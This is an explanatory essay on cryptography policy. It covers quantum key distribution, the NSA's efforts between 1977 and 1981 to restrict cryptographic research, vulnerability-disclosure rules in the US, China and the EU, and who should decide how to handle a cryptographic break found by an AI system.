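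Storage is now cheap enough to make this practical for text. An embassy that sends 10 megabytes a day could use a one-terabyte drive for 270 years, but a continuous video call at two megabits a second would use it up in 46 days. A bank could give each customer a memory card at a branch, and a one-gigabyte card would cover a million payments of one kilobyte each.

The open web could not work this way, because a shop would have to send every visitor a card of secret digits before their first visit. To let devices verify software updates, a manufacturer would have to share separate secret digits with each one it sold, because nobody could make a signature that everyone could check. Printing an update's fingerprint in a newspaper would not help, because an attacker could build a malicious file with the same fingerprint.

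### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) could replace some of the couriers. In the version that Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published in 1984, Alice sends Bob single particles of light. She encodes each random bit using one of two settings, and Bob measures it with a setting he chooses at random. They then announce their settings publicly and keep the bits for which the settings matched.

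An eavesdropper has to guess the setting too. When she guesses wrong, she disturbs the particle, and Bob then gets the wrong bit half the time. If she measures every particle and sends it on, about a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep will disagree, which they can detect by comparing a sample. The security comes from physics and would hold even in Algorithmica, if the equipment behaves as the theory assumes.

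Alice and Bob also have to know that they are talking to each other. Otherwise an attacker can run a separate exchange with each of them. They can authenticate each other with a short secret shared in advance, which they can replenish from the keys they make. In Minicrypt they could use hash-based signatures instead.

QKD also needs special links. After 100 kilometres of ordinary optical fibre, about 1% of the light remains, and amplifiers can't copy the light particles without disturbing them. Longer routes use relay stations that have access to the key. China's 2,000-kilometre line from Beijing to Shanghai has 32. Satellites cover longer distances, but they usually act as relays too.

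The NSA does not recommend quantum key distribution (QKD) for national security systems, and Britain's NCSC does not endorse it for government or military use. Both prefer post-quantum cryptography, which runs on existing equipment. Among the NSA's objections are that QKD needs prior authentication, requires costly hardware that is hard to patch, and creates a risk from insiders at relay stations. The NSA also warns that an attacker can block the key exchange by disturbing it, and that real devices have flaws that the theory does not account for. In 2010 researchers showed that they could shine bright light into the detectors of two commercial systems and copy the keys without raising an alarm.

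Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf of ETH Zurich replied to the NSA in 2023 that some of its objections were unjustified and that engineers could expect to solve others. Supporters point out that an attacker has to break the authentication during the exchange, so a later break doesn't expose the keys. Newer designs don't require users to trust the detectors, and future quantum repeaters might remove the need for trusted relays. The objection about blocking applies to any cable, since an attacker can cut it.

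The agencies' preference makes sense while post-quantum cryptography works, but their main reason for it would disappear if public-key cryptography failed. QKD would then compete with couriers carrying keys on drives. A link that produced a million bits of key a second would take three months to deliver as much as a one-terabyte drive, though its keys couldn't be secretly copied in a warehouse, as a drive's could. QKD could connect government offices or a bank's data centres in one city, but not phones or home computers.

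How much traffic such a link could protect depends on which world we live in. In Minicrypt, even a slow link would be enough, because a single 256-bit AES key could protect a great deal of traffic. In Algorithmica, every bit of a message would use up a bit of key, so a link that produced a million bits of key a second could protect only a million bits of traffic a second.

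## Who decides what happens to such an answer

Whoever holds a break usually decides what to do with it, because few laws give the decision to anyone else. In the United States, a mathematician who got a fast factoring method from an AI system could probably post it online legally. US officials have sought more control over such results since the 1970s, when researchers outside government began publishing work on public-key cryptography.

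### The dispute of 1977–81

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, planned a symposium that included several papers on cryptography. A member, Joseph Meyer, warned in a letter that the society and the speakers might face prosecution under a law on arms exports. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers to make sure their universities would back them legally. The government took no action, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research.

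Martin Hellman had earlier tried to stay out of the NSA's way, but its staff wouldn't tell him which topics to avoid. An AI company that wanted its model to refuse dangerous questions would face the same difficulty, since a list of forbidden questions would reveal which questions have dangerous answers.

The government could also use a law that lets it keep inventions secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to discuss it only with federal agents, or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the office lifted both orders in 1978. The law is still in force, but it mainly affects people who apply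 for patents, and someone who finds an attack doesn't need a patent.

According to The Encryption Compendium, the NSA then asked Congress for a law limiting publication of cryptographic research, but did not get one. In 1980 the agency tried to influence research funding. Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's inventors, had applied to the National Science Foundation for grants. Inman wrote that publishing their likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested they talk to the NSA about funding instead. The foundation still funded both men.

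A nine-member group of academics and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance for the work. They proposed a voluntary trial instead:

1. An author sends the NSA a paper when submitting it to a journal.
2. The NSA promptly returns it with any cuts, changes or delays it wants, and explains them as far as it can.
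3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author remains free to publish whatever the reviewers say.

By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through this process. The NSA raised concerns about two of them and settled both with the authors. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one. The NSA was also dissatisfied, because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would still be published. The trial had shown that researchers would accept small changes, but it had not shown whether they would hold back a major discovery.

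The review later fell out of use for reasons that are poorly documented, but it depended on conditions that soon disappeared. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The Cryptology ePrint Archive now receives more than 2,000 a year from all over the world. Authors also lost nothing by ignoring the NSA. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish Ralph Merkle's paper on ciphers. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online, and the NSA dropped the matter.

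### Rules for software flaws

The United States, China and the European Union now have rules about who must be told about a software flaw, but none of those rules was designed for a mathematical attack.

US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for spying, police work or military operations. The White House published the current charter in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. A board then discusses the flaw. Its members come from the White House budget office, the CIA, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury.

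The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs this against the flaw's value to spies, police and the military. It also considers what would happen to US companies and foreign relations if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board reviews each year any flaw it has kept secret.

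The charter has exceptions for sensitive operations and for information that a company or foreign government supplied under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders can't tell how often officials use these exceptions. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but it didn't report how many it kept secret.

A broken algorithm might count as a flaw under the charter, which defines the term broadly. An agency that finds a weakness in NSA-approved cryptography must report it to the NSA, which then submits it to the board. The NSA, which has the most to gain from secrecy, would therefore present the case to the other agencies. The process places no duty on private companies. If an AI company shared a break under a confidentiality agreement, the exception for such agreements might apply.

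China gives the state earlier access. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a patch, or reveal an unpublished one to anyone abroad except the vendor. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months after the company told Apache about Log4Shell without promptly telling the ministry. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council that the ministry shared its database with organisations linked to China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' growing use of zero-days. Microsoft had no direct proof, because outsiders can't see which reports the spies used.

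The Chinese rule doesn't clearly cover a factoring method, because the flaw isn't in any particular company's product. Officials could still argue that every company using RSA had to report it. A researcher in Beijing might also hesitate to warn foreign cryptographers, because those cryptographers are not vendors.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and, once they have a fix, a final report within 14 days. These go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency. The team normally informs its counterparts in other countries, but can delay this for security reasons. Before the law passed, dozens of security specialists objected that it would give many government agencies access to unpatched flaws,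 which they might leak or use for spying.

This law would do little about a secret mathematical break. Nobody has to report anything until there is reliable evidence of an attack on a product, and someone who decrypts recorded traffic at home leaves no such evidence.

### AI companies

None of these rules gives AI companies clear instructions, so the companies have made their own arrangements. Before publishing its July attacks, Anthropic gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. It wrote that academia, government and industry would all need to help decide what to do about a break with immediate effects. As of 4 December, it had not published a procedure for handling such a break.

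The cryptographers who saw Anthropic's lattice papers early included members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that the group then assessed the papers with Anthropic's encouragement. CIRG's members could write what they liked, but Anthropic had decided what to show them and when.

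The secret partly leaked before publication, when three researchers who had read the papers described them anonymously to reporters for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). This did no obvious harm, because nobody could run the attack. If the break had been practical, attackers could have learned from one such conversation which algorithm to study.

OpenAI chose reviewers in advance for its claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams asked for all the raw data, and the company agreed to publish it and pay for a conference, according to Enter.co. The day before, a panel of mathematics advisers had recommended that companies avoid appointing reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some researchers access that others lack.

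The advisers' objection is convincing for a theorem, because other mathematicians could check the theorem just as well and publishing it would endanger no one. But some people have to see a practical break first so they can prepare repairs. Their early access would be worth far more than early access to a theorem, since someone who learned early that Bitcoin's signatures were insecure, for example, could sell before the price fell.

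An AI company has power over a break that its model finds because it can see the answer first, decide whom to tell, and try to stop the model from giving the same answer to other customers. It has commercial reasons to publish impressive results, and reasons to keep quiet if a break would frighten its customers or displease officials. It usually knows little about hospitals' old equipment or how long a bank needs to replace its keys, and it may not notice that a customer has obtained a break.

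If several companies have the same break, the least cautious can decide for all of them by publishing it. If each of five companies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 41%. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. This risk is a good reason for companies to agree on a procedure before any of them finds a break.

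### Vendors and cryptographers

Vendors have to do most of the repairs, so any plan needs their advice. They know what they can replace and how long it will take. But a vendor has reasons to play down a flaw that would embarrass it, and often knows little about other companies' products that contain its code.

The largest vendors could also gain from early knowledge. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the eight companies jointly called for faster migration in December after private briefings. They included Google and Microsoft, which develop AI, run cloud services and make browsers. Telling such companies first protects many people quickly, but it also gives them a head start over smaller competitors, which a fair procedure would try to keep short.

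Outside cryptographers are better able to judge whether an attack works and how far others might improve it. They also risk their reputations if they exaggerate. But they compete for credit, and some have financial ties to systems that a break could affect. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* identifies Chris Peikert, a CIRG member, as chief scientific officer of the Algorand Foundation, which supports a blockchain. Such ties are common in a small field and don't make someone's judgment wrong, but the group would need rules on disclosing them and on when a member should step aside.

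Coin Insider also reports that Peikert wants AI companies to give university researchers access to their strongest models and the computing time needed for serious testing. Researchers could then look for a break themselves instead of relying on what a company chooses to show them. It would also mean that more people might find one and have to decide what to do with it.

### A government that can use the break

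The NSA has more expertise and secure facilities than any university panel. It also has the strongest reason to want a cryptographic break for itself. The agency protects US systems and spies on foreign ones, which often use the same algorithms.

The NSA has sometimes reported flaws so that they could be fixed. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about one that let attackers make malicious files appear to come from a trusted source. The CyberWire's *The Week that Was* (2020) reports that Anne Neuberger, who ran the agency's cyber-security directorate, urged network owners to install the patch at once. In other cases the NSA has kept flaws secret for spying, as it did for more than five years with the one exploited by EternalBlue. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency pursued both aims in the 2000s, helping to secure public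 communications while promoting an algorithm that its own spies could break.

The best-known case is Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption keys, which became a NIST standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, which the NSA supplied. Anyone who knows a secret number linking the points can predict later output from a small sample of earlier output, and work out the keys. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted this weakness, and NIST withdrew the method the next year.

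The leaks led to two attempts at reform. SecurityWeek reported that an outside panel, including Ron Rivest and the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, examined how NIST sets its standards. The resulting report called for an open process, though federal law still directs NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA, according to AFCEA. Truthdig's *Presidential Panel to NSA* reports that President Obama's review group proposed moving the NSA's protective arm out of the agency. The NSA instead merged that arm with its spying operations in 2016, then set up a new internal cyber-security directorate in 2019.

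Keeping both jobs together helps because people who attack foreign systems know what an enemy could do to American ones. But it also means the same director answers for both jobs when they conflict. The warning of 2 December shows that the NSA will sometimes tell people to abandon vulnerable systems. It is weaker evidence of what the agency would do with a break that only it knew about, because several AI companies already knew of these discoveries and the NSA had little hope of keeping them to itself.

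The US government can put pressure on a company that wants to publish. In June 2026 it blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026). The White House later reversed the decision, according to The Contrarian's *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure*. Although the dispute was not about a cryptographic break, a company that had just been through it might hesitate to refuse a request not to publish.

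Officials would find it harder to silence an individual. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government had violated Daniel Bernstein's freedom of speech by requiring a licence to publish encryption code. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. Courts have not settled whether the same protection would cover a working attack on RSA.

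Congress could supervise these decisions, but so far it has had trouble finding out about them. On 30 November Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and officials from CISA, NIST and the Director of National Intelligence, according to MeriTalk. Walkinshaw and Thompson are Democrats, and the Republican chairman decides whether to hold the briefing. It would let them question the companies, but they couldn't tell voters what they learned.

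### Users in other countries

About 95% of internet users live outside the United States. They depend on the same algorithms as Americans but have no representative on the board that decides which flaws the US government keeps secret. The board considers relations with other countries, but that is different from considering the safety of their people. Foreigners have no say under China's rules either.

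On 3 December a European Commission spokesman said the EU agreed with the US assessment and shared its concerns, according to SITA's *Únia v reakcii na varovania na riziká AI pre šifrovacie systémy* (2026). TGCOM24's *L'IA può indebolire la crittografia* describes an emergency meeting of European intelligence chiefs about the threat, but this is a single broadcaster's account. Even if European governments learn the details, their spy agencies face the same temptation as the NSA. Britain's NCSC, for example, advises the public on security but is part of GCHQ.

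An international body could represent more of the people at risk. But its members would have trouble trusting each other. The United States, for example, would be very unlikely to give China a working attack on American banks. With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder could show that a break existed without revealing the method, and the body could then decide when to warn the public. Its members would still learn which algorithm was weak, though, and each could start searching for the attack on its own.

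### A standing review body

Bill Wright, who runs government affairs at the technology company Everpure, told MeriTalk that the government needed a formal process for evaluating, disclosing and responding to breaks found with AI. CIRG already offers advice and could become a permanent panel with more authority. There is less to build on internationally. In 2017 a working group organised by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung agreed to draft principles that would take human rights and other countries into account in managing software flaws, according to the think tank's *Working Group on "Encryption Policy & Government Hacking"*.

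| Body | What it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US government board | A law or presidential order covering discoveries by companies, a chair from outside the spy agencies, and reports to Congress | Officials could still keep a break for spying, and foreigners would have no vote |
| Independent panel of cryptographers | Advance promises from AI companies to submit their findings, secure computers, funding, legal protection, and rules on conflicts of interest | It could not compel a company or government to cooperate |
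| International body | An agreement between governments, staff that all of them trust, and a way to check claims without receiving the method | Rival governments might refuse to join or might exploit what they learned |

An independent panel looks the easiest to set up, because companies could agree to it without a new law. Its members would need to see the evidence. The group of 1980 didn't, so it couldn't judge the NSA's case for secrecy. The panel should also include people who run hospitals, banks and device factories, since cryptographers can estimate how long an attack would take but not how long a factory needs to replace its equipment. Members from several countries would give users abroad some voice.

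The panel would also need a rule for what happens if its members can't agree. Software vendors delayed repairs until researchers set deadlines, and a government that wanted to use a break could delay a decision too. The AI companies could promise in advance that the panel may warn the public after, say, 60 days unless its members vote for more time. Each further delay would need another vote, and the panel could keep voting for delay if the broken algorithm had no replacement and cryptographers were still looking for one.
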